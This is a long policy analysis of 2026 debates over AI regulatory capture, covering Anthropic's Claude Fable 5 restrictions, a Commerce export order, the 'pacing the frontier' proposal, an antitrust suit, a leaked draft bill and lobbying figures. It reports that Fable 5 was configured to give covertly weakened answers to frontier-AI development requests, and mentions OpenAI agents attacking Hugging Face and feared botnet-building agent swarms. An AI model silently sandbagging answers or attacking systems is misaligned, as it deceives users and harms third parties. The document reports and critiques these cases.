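The accusation of regulatory capture came within hours. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted it the same day, and the top comment on the programmers' forum Hacker News accused the leading company of using the state to keep competitors away. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), several commenters saw the duty to protect weights as a way to make it hard to release models openly within the law. Others noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compared the plan to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for any generic drug to pass. It also quoted the commentator Arnaud Bertrand, who summarized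 Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition".

The duty to secure model weights is the weaker half of this case. The framework treats security as a defence against outside attackers and disloyal staff, and it defines a reportable theft as "unauthorized" removal of weights. A company that publishes its own weights has authorised their release. The essay's sentence about protecting weights sounds incompatible with publishing them when read alone, but a legislator could remove that doubt with one sentence, which Anthropic could have written itself.

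Testing is the bigger obstacle for open models because, under the framework, evaluators would take a model's safeguards into account when judging its danger, and users can remove those safeguards from an open model. According to Fortune (2026), researchers have shown that someone with the weights can always get around even the refusals trained into the model. Of two equally capable hacking models, one sold through its developer's servers might pass because its filters work, while one intended for open release would fail.

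SB 1047 put large open developers at a similar disadvantage, and whether that is worth accepting again depends on how dangerous such models are. The danger was mostly speculative in 2024, but by June 2026 the NSA and the Treasury were taking the danger of at least one model seriously.

### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had given its critics better material on 9 June, the day before the essay, when it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos model for general use. Its launch post described the model's filters for dangerous requests, which covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). When a request triggered a filter, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and the user would be told.

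The post did not mention another safeguard, which critics found in a paragraph of the 319-page technical report. If Fable detected a request for help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The low percentage offers limited reassurance, because very few people build frontier models and those who do are Anthropic's competitors.

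Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science". Ball wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". The criticism carried weight because AI safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic joined in. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research: "They've said they'll sabotage others who try". Ng's 2023 charge that large companies would rather not compete had rested mostly on inference about their motives, but Anthropic had now stated in writing that it would hold back developers of competing models, and had given safety as the reason.

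Anthropic's technical report, *System Card* (2026), gives that reason. The company worried about speeding up AI development overall, and in particular about helping other developers build equally risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the filter would enforce the rule against those most willing to break it. Anthropic had described the same worry in a risk report in February, so the rationale predated the backlash.

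But the rationale fits the policy badly. The filter responded to the subject of a request regardless of the requester's safety record, so a rival with strict safeguards got the same weakened answer as a careless one. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own staff used the model extensively. If the concern was the overall pace of development, the obvious first step was to limit Anthropic's own use as well. The secrecy is easier to explain, because a hidden filter is harder to evade, but it left researchers unable to tell whether a bad answer had been sabotaged.

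Anthropic revised the policy within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Fortune, and the company apologised. Users of its apps can now see when an older model is answering, and software that calls Fable directly receives a refusal with a reason. The restriction stayed in place. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop the whole category of refusals (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

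None of this was regulatory capture, because there was no regulator. Anthropic restricted its own product, and customers who objected could switch to OpenAI or download an open model. They could not have avoided a legal rule that way. The episode resembles the strategy of raising rivals' costs, here by withholding a useful tool, and competition law is the natural way to challenge it. It bears on the capture argument indirectly, as evidence about whether Anthropic can be trusted to separate safety from its own advantage when one rule serves both. In this case Anthropic chose such a rule and hid it, then disclosed the rule without changing it.

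### The Commerce Department's order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government restricted the same models for a different reason. The Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quoted the company. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off every customer's access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted partners.

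According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the government's concern as a possible way to bypass the filters on cybersecurity requests. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restriction on 30 June, Cybersecurity News reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

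| Restriction | Who imposed it | Who lost access | Force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on Mythos Preview, spring | White House | Companies waiting to join Project Glasswing | Request without specific legal authority | Anthropic complied |
| Limit on frontier AI development, 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5 users building large models | Company policy | Made visible, not removed |
| Ban on foreign nationals, 12 June | Commerce Department | Foreigners by order; in practice everybody | Export-control law | Withdrawn after 18 days |

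Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any new licensing power, but the disclaimer applied only to its own section of the order and did not affect the export laws. Commerce could therefore require a licence for one company's models without a published standard or outside test. This supports Amodei's proposal, which would make officials apply the same standards to every covered developer and let companies appeal. The ban also counts against the expectation that an incumbent will control its regulator, since the company most often accused of capture lost the use of its best product for 18 days.

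### Open weights in July

In July a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and US officials considered restricting such models. Nvidia organised a letter against restrictions, which Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed. Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed, and Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not. Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

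In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and repeated his fear, from a January essay, that authoritarian governments could use superior AI for military dominance or repression. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent this, and conceded that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition. He instead wanted tighter chip export controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

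Mike Masnick, who edits the technology policy site Techdirt, was unconvinced. He wrote in his headline that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good" (Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). That exaggerates, because most open models would never reach the testing threshold. But the request about distillation deserves suspicion. Copying a stronger model's behaviour is a cheap way for a challenger to catch up, and Anthropic's models are among those worth copying. The request also has a safety rationale, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but of the three requests it helps Anthropic's business most directly.

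### The August exchange

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might be "the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who repeated his charge of regulatory capture, later noted that Amodei had not personally denied the remark (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). An anonymous, second-hand quotation and a company's denial are both poor evidence, and neither is relevant to what a particular rule would do.

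Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and a testing plan that sets harder tests for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. He also interpreted the summer's "Pacing the Frontier" letter as a call to slow the best models without constraining those catching up. He argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation because it needs so much computation, and that open weights shift some of that power to whoever owns the most chips. He thought fair institutions could spread power more widely, just as courts protect weak people better than mobs do.

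The text of the state laws supports Amodei's claim about exemptions. His June framework supports it less fully, because its test would cover well-funded start-ups, and the policy on Fable 5 contradicts it. That policy was not a proposed law, but it shows how Anthropic treated challengers when it could write the rule alone. Amodei also endorsed Demis Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA relies on fees from the firms it oversees, so the details of that plan matter to anyone worried about capture.

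Sacks replied that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with waiting in line. He wrote that a new agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and that China would not impose the same delays on itself. Kahn answered that restaurants and carmakers survive safety rules, but the restaurant comparison doesn't help much because opening a restaurant costs far less than a billion dollars.

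The queue is a serious objection to mandatory testing, particularly if a Chinese developer can publish comparable weights in the meantime, but it fits poorly with the charge of capture. When only the most advanced models have to wait, the delay does the most harm to the leading company, whose lead may be only a few months, and gives its competitors time to catch up. Sacks could still be right that Anthropic would gain if the agency later extended its tests to less advanced models, but that is a reason to oppose the extension, and the harm he described in August would fall first on Anthropic.

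## The proposals to slow frontier AI, September to December 2026

In August, Sacks warned that a testing agency would leave AI models waiting in long queues. On 12 September, Amodei proposed that the leading companies slow down. Critics had usually said that large AI companies wanted the law to hold back smaller rivals, but many now said the companies wanted permission to stop competing with each other.

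### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, as AI systems increasingly helped build their successors (recursive self-improvement). He also saw the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

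By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, lasting access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
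3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Companies can take the first step separately, but the second requires an agreement among competitors, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it were legally challenging. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. That waiver is a modest request compared with limits on the rate of progress, because such limits determine how quickly competing products improve.

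Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordination would let companies use that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Members of a cartel get the same benefit, because they can all ease off without expecting to lose customers to each other.

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk, whose AI company now belongs to SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Hassabis supported the call more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*). Microsoft's Nadella also agreed, while Nvidia's Huang had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

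Musk's three words committed him to nothing, and in May he was among those who spoke to Trump shortly before the White House called off an order on voluntary testing. Altman's promise carried more weight because outsiders could check whether he kept it. Huang's dissent fits his business interests, since slower development could mean fewer chip sales.

The supporters had commercial reasons too. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allowed that the call might be sincere but thought a slowdown would also help the leading labs strategically. A model that stays at the frontier for a year earns more than one that a rival overtakes in three months. However, a leading company gains from a slowdown only if its challengers slow down too. Amodei's second step would not bind Chinese developers, and Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models in July. If the companies had only wanted to protect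 their lead, they would also have needed the third step, which was the least likely to happen.

### Sacks's answer

Sacks, who chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology, replied within a day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. The easiest way not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), he wrote, "is for you to agree not to build it". He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop demanding an approval process that would supersede product liability, the law that makes companies pay for injuries their defective products cause.

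He told Bloomberg that safety was a company's basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining with it, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, that companies releasing unsafe models should face lawsuits. He described the industry as a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. He also supported transparency and auditing standards, provided that the auditors had no cosy ties to any AI company. In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic".

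Sacks was right that Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to slow down, but his charge about liability fits OpenAI better. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for protection from liability in return for voluntary cooperation, whereas Anthropic wrote in its June framework that compliance should not make a company immune from lawsuits.

His advice also carried a legal risk. Antitrust law doesn't prevent Anthropic from slowing down on its own, but if Anthropic and OpenAI "agree" not to build a product, they may be doing what he accused them of wanting to do.

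### What antitrust law permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide for itself to delay a model, and it may copy a rival's decision if the two have no understanding. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint research or shared safety tests against the harm to competition, but they are much harsher towards competitors who agree to limit what they sell.

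Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Justice Department has also challenged an alleged agreement to slow innovation. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. The comparison isn't exact, because the carmakers allegedly delayed a technology that protected the public, while Amodei wanted to delay one he thought dangerous. But under the 1978 decision, a judge cannot excuse an agreement simply because the product it slows is dangerous.

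On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

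The plaintiffs had no leaked emails, so they relied on the executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Stan describes how they used Amodei's statement that companies would need a waiver. Two days after Amodei wrote this, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day Lehane, its policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the conduct was legally risky and went ahead anyway.

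The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the 1978 decision suggests they don't need to. Sincerity has been central to the capture argument since 2023, but it hardly matters in this case. The plaintiffs' harder problem is proving that the companies agreed on something definite. Praising a goal in public is different from promising to delay a model, and a subscriber must also show that a better product would otherwise have arrived sooner.

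The lawsuit nevertheless illustrates a problem that Felstead (2025) had described ten months earlier in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Felstead argued that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation. By contrast, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The facts partly support each side. Altman's decision to go ahead suggests that the companies could do without a waiver, but they were sued within a week.

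In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover a joint campaign for legislation, even one intended to hurt a competitor. AI companies can therefore jointly lobby Congress to slow everybody down without the risk of triple damages that a private agreement to slow down would carry. Antitrust law gives companies that want a slowdown a reason to ask for regulation, which exposes them to the charge of regulatory capture.

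### Could one company slow down alone?

Sacks's alternative depends on whether liability would make a company restrain itself. Suppose slowing down costs a company $4 billion in sales over a year and cuts the chance that its models cause a disaster from 5 percent to 1 percent. If courts would make it pay for all the damage, slowing down becomes worthwhile once the damage exceeds $100 billion, because 4 percent of $100 billion is $4 billion. The botnet that Amodei described could cause more damage than that.

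But a company with $50 billion in assets cannot pay more than that, so its expected saving is at most $2 billion and it would keep racing. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and they are useless if a disaster leaves nobody to sue. Liability therefore works better against the moderate harms of ordinary products than against the catastrophes Amodei had in mind.

Product liability is also hard to reconcile with the defence of small developers. The state transparency laws exempt start-ups from most duties, while product liability usually has no revenue threshold. In 2024, the investors behind "Little Tech" opposed SB 1047 partly because a developer might be liable for what others did with its open weights. The European Union has chosen strict liability, so a company pays for damage from a defective product even if it was not careless. From 9 December its rules treat standalone software as a product,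 but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An American rule without a similar exception could hurt open developers more than the transparency laws that Sacks attacked.

Voluntary restraint has worked better for practices that require less sacrifice than slowing development. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators on the day Altman matched it. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. By mid-November, OpenAI had agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

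Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that such arrangements were enough. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replied that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot. He added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. This doesn't show that the worry was false, but it gives outsiders a sense of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for it.

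### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the company's June framework. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
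- The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results.
- Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

The enforcement procedure was weaker than this list suggests. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry" and noted that the draft did not tell the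 judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

The draft would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. In June Anthropic had written that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strict, and this draft did not appear to meet that condition. Hashim credited the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

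From the left, Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) attacked the casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft. The headline exaggerates, because the draft did not legalise any deaths, but the threshold was a serious weakness. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks a company must plan for and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government could intervene. A threshold that works for planning and disclosure can be far too high for an emergency power.

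Sacks had the opposite complaint. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

Sacks's objection has merit because a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computation gets cheaper. If the law also has a revenue and spending test like the one in Anthropic's June framework, it would cover a few well-funded start-ups, but "most of Silicon Valley" would be a large exaggeration. Otherwise, Sacks would be largely right in the long run.

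The two complaints partly conflict. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, because the draft let them certify themselves. If Bullock is right, the start-ups Sacks worried about would pay little for audits. An incumbent that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have demanded expensive, licensed auditors.

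For open-weight developers, the timing of a block would matter more than the price of an audit. No court can recall published weights, so the draft's main power would not work on an open model unless evaluators and judges acted before its release. The draft would therefore have been easier on open developers than the compulsory tests Amodei had proposed in June, but also less effective at stopping a dangerous open model.

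*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an explanation from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the June ideas in legislative language, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic would like to become law. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised a revision. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) notes that the company, long seen as promoting safety, was now on the defensive.

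The episode is the best evidence so far that Anthropic's private requests could differ from its public ones, but it does not show the company seeking strict rules to crush its rivals. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. That fear is a plausible reaction to the Commerce Department's June order, which had led Anthropic to take its best models off the market. Still, a weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws is a form of capture that Wei and colleagues described in 2024.

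### Amodei's five principles and the bills in Congress

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI could take over its own development, and would slow frontier development as a whole. The government would be able to block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

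Amodei also moved away from the leaked draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. On liability, Amodei wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies", but he disagreed with Sacks's view that liability alone was enough. Mowshowitz, who had severely criticised the draft, agreed with Amodei on both points but thought Anthropic's idea of responsible development was still "woefully inadequate".

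Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan regulatory capture. That accusation fits the waiting period poorly, since it would bind the companies whose models are strong enough to help build their successors, while weaker competitors kept working. The cartel objection is stronger, because the leading companies would all face the same limit and could spend less on racing each other. But if Congress imposed the limit, its terms would be public and legislators could change them, unlike the terms of a private agreement.

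A waiting period would also work differently for open-weight models. A closed developer can keep its new model from its own researchers for 90 days, but if an open developer published its model during that time, every other laboratory could use it. Congress would have to delay publication too, or accept that the limit would have little effect.

Members of Congress were also writing bills. Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Like Anthropic's draft, it required outside evaluators and overrode state frontier laws, but it also set standards and licensing requirements for the evaluators. Trahan later revised it. By 4 December, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had proposed the MONITOR Act, and there was a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compared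 the three proposals. All would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | Anthropic's leaked draft | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author or backers | Anthropic | Trahan | Schiff | Includes one Republican |
| Power over releases | Commerce must win a court order | Government can block dangerous models | Advanced models need approval before release | Government can block dangerous models and limit the growth of capabilities |
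| Other main feature | Evaluators certify themselves | No binding federal safety standards | Approval applies in advance | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions |
| State frontier laws | Overridden | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023 and that Ng feared. Approval before release is also the hardest condition for open-weight developers to meet, because users can remove their models' safeguards. The effect on start-ups depends on how "advanced" is defined. A rule that covers only the strongest models would exempt nearly all start-ups, while one with a low compute threshold would create the queues that Sacks fears.

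The SAFE AI Act takes up two demands made by the companies' critics. It would give government evaluators the official authority that Karpf found METR lacked, and its liability for harm to third parties resembles the remedy that Sacks and Khan both favoured. The liability covers actions that developers did not intend, such as an agent hacking a stranger's computer, which is narrower than the question SB 1047 raised about criminals who retrain open models. Developers of open models would still worry about being liable for an agent that misbehaves on somebody else's machine, where they can neither watch nor stop it. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time for people who share Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months.

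### Opposition to the companies and opposition to rules

By autumn 2026 people with very different politics were accusing AI companies of writing their own rules. The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), an article by the law professor Zephyr Teachout, says the industry is asking for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator for AI alone, and preemption of state laws. Teachout objects that all three would separate AI regulation from the law that binds everyone else. Andreessen had also feared a government-protected cartel, but he wanted the government to leave AI companies alone, while Teachout wanted it to apply existing laws.

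Conservative writers focused on Amodei. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) said he "must be the most annoying CEO in the country". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) repeated the argument that companies need no permission to slow down. That argument is sound against a waiver, but it is a weak objection to a law, which Amodei wanted so that his competitors would slow down too.

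The critics' conclusions differ more than their accusations do:

| Critic | Objection | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The alarm is a political conspiracy and a slowdown helps China | No slowdown |
| Sacks | The companies want a cartel and freedom from liability | Companies restrain themselves; courts and independent auditors check them |
| Hanley and Rao | The request for an antitrust exemption is a ruse | Carefully structured safety talks for now |
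| Teachout | The industry wants to escape ordinary law | Enforce antitrust law and let states act |
| Karpf | The industry cannot police itself | Regulation with real penalties |
| Calvin and Hashim | Anthropic's draft was too weak | A stronger federal law |

Only Trump's position comes close to having no rules. Sacks falls between Trump and the other critics, since he opposed approval but accepted audits. The other critics rejected rules written by the companies and wanted the government or the courts to constrain those companies more. Their distrust of Anthropic therefore doesn't show that they support deregulation, though a politician who opposes all rules can easily quote them as if they did.

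By September, members of both parties were moving towards transparency and audits, including some who had worried about burdening start-ups. The clearest case is Obernolte, who appeared to rule out mandatory safety standards in the spring but by July was co-sponsoring compulsory evaluation by licensed outsiders. Safety advocates led the attack on Anthropic's draft, although Yandle's theory also implied that they would stay allied with the companies, as Baptists had with bootleggers. Bengio was advising people through Transformer, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

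### Trump and the position in December

Trump rejected the slowdown while visiting Ireland, saying it would give China an advantage and blaming unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy". According to Grech, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at an event, and described the campaign for a slowdown as politically motivated.

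Trump's accusation was cruder than Vance's advice in Paris to ask who would benefit from a proposed rule. Trump alleged a conspiracy without explaining how anyone would profit from it, so there was no claim about costs, thresholds or open models to check.

The administration was less dismissive than the president's posts. In September it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By November Amodei was also citing a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he said had advocated embedded evaluators across the industry. Both measures were consistent with the June order. The president preferred voluntary arrangements and his own discretion to legal requirements, even when the companies asked for such requirements.

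On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards required before each increase. This was another proposal for an agreement among competitors, and consumers had sued OpenAI over the previous one ten weeks earlier.

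None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. Voters elected a new Congress in the midterms on 3 November, and any bill that the current Congress fails to pass by 3 January will lapse, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January.

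## What lobbying, campaign money and research show across the cases

By December 2026 the same few companies had taken sides on seven sets of proposals. A company that wants strict rules to hold back its rivals should favor them repeatedly, so its record across the cases is a better test than its position on any single bill. The table includes private positions revealed by leaks or records requests. A dash means the company took no prominent side.

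| Proposal | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Anthropic | Venture investors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | Asked for it | DeepMind staff co-wrote a paper floating it | Chief AI scientist opposed it | Leaders divided on the danger | Chief executive signed the extinction statement | Opposed | No law |
| EU AI Act | Privately sought lighter duties; signed the code | Sought lighter duties; signed the code | Refused the code | Sought lighter duties; signed the code | Signed the code | — | Binding duties, enforceable since August 2026 |
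| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Raised concerns | Raised concerns | — | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Opposed | Vetoed |
| Blocking state AI laws, 2025 | Asked for it | Asked for it | — | — | Opposed the ten-year ban | Sacks and Krishnan backed it from the White House | Senate deleted the ban 99 to 1; executive order followed |
| State transparency laws, 2025–26 | Accepted California's after it passed; endorsed Illinois's | — | — | — | Endorsed both | Opposed Illinois's | Three states passed laws |
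| Federal testing, 2026 | Favoured a voluntary order | — | Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he shelved the first order | — | Favoured the order, then asked for mandatory tests | Sacks opposed the first order | Narrower voluntary order |
| Pacing, 2026 | Agreed | Cautious support | — | Agreed | Proposed it; its private draft bill was weaker than its public line | Sacks opposed | No law by 4 December |

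Most incumbents did not lobby for strict rules, contrary to the capture argument's prediction. Google asked the EU for lighter duties, objected to SB 1047 and wanted federal law to override state rules. Meta opposed nearly every proposal. Google and Microsoft came closest to doing what Ng alleges when they told the House of Lords that powerful open models needed more guardrails.

OpenAI is harder to classify. Until 2026 it favoured a strict law in principle but resisted the ones actually drafted. Then it endorsed the Illinois law, whose audit requirements apply to OpenAI but to almost no smaller companies. It may have changed its mind about the danger, or decided that complying would cost little and that refusing to endorse the law would look bad. Neither explanation involves using the law against start-ups.

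Anthropic fits the prediction best. It has repeatedly asked for binding rules since 2025 and drafted one itself. But the state laws it endorsed exempted nearly all small developers, so the rivals it could hope to burden were other large developers. In early 2024, a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, because it then pays little more while its competitors have to catch up. More than a year later, Anthropic told California that SB 53 would formalise what it already did.

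If venture investors and their allies opposed rules because rules crush small firms, their opposition should have weakened as the exemptions for those firms grew, but it mostly did not. The American Innovators Network opposed the Illinois bill even though it exempted the companies the network represents. Only Build American AI came around to it, after the bill had passed.

### Federal lobbying

Spending is a better guide than stated positions to how much a company cares about an issue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google in the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying of all kinds in the first three months of 2026, including $7.1 million by Meta.

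The next table compares two quarters. The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and the 2026 figures from Issue One, a political reform group. The two sources may count subsidiaries differently, so only the large changes are very informative.

| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | nearly $6 million |
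| Google (Alphabet) | $3.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $1 million | $1.97 million |

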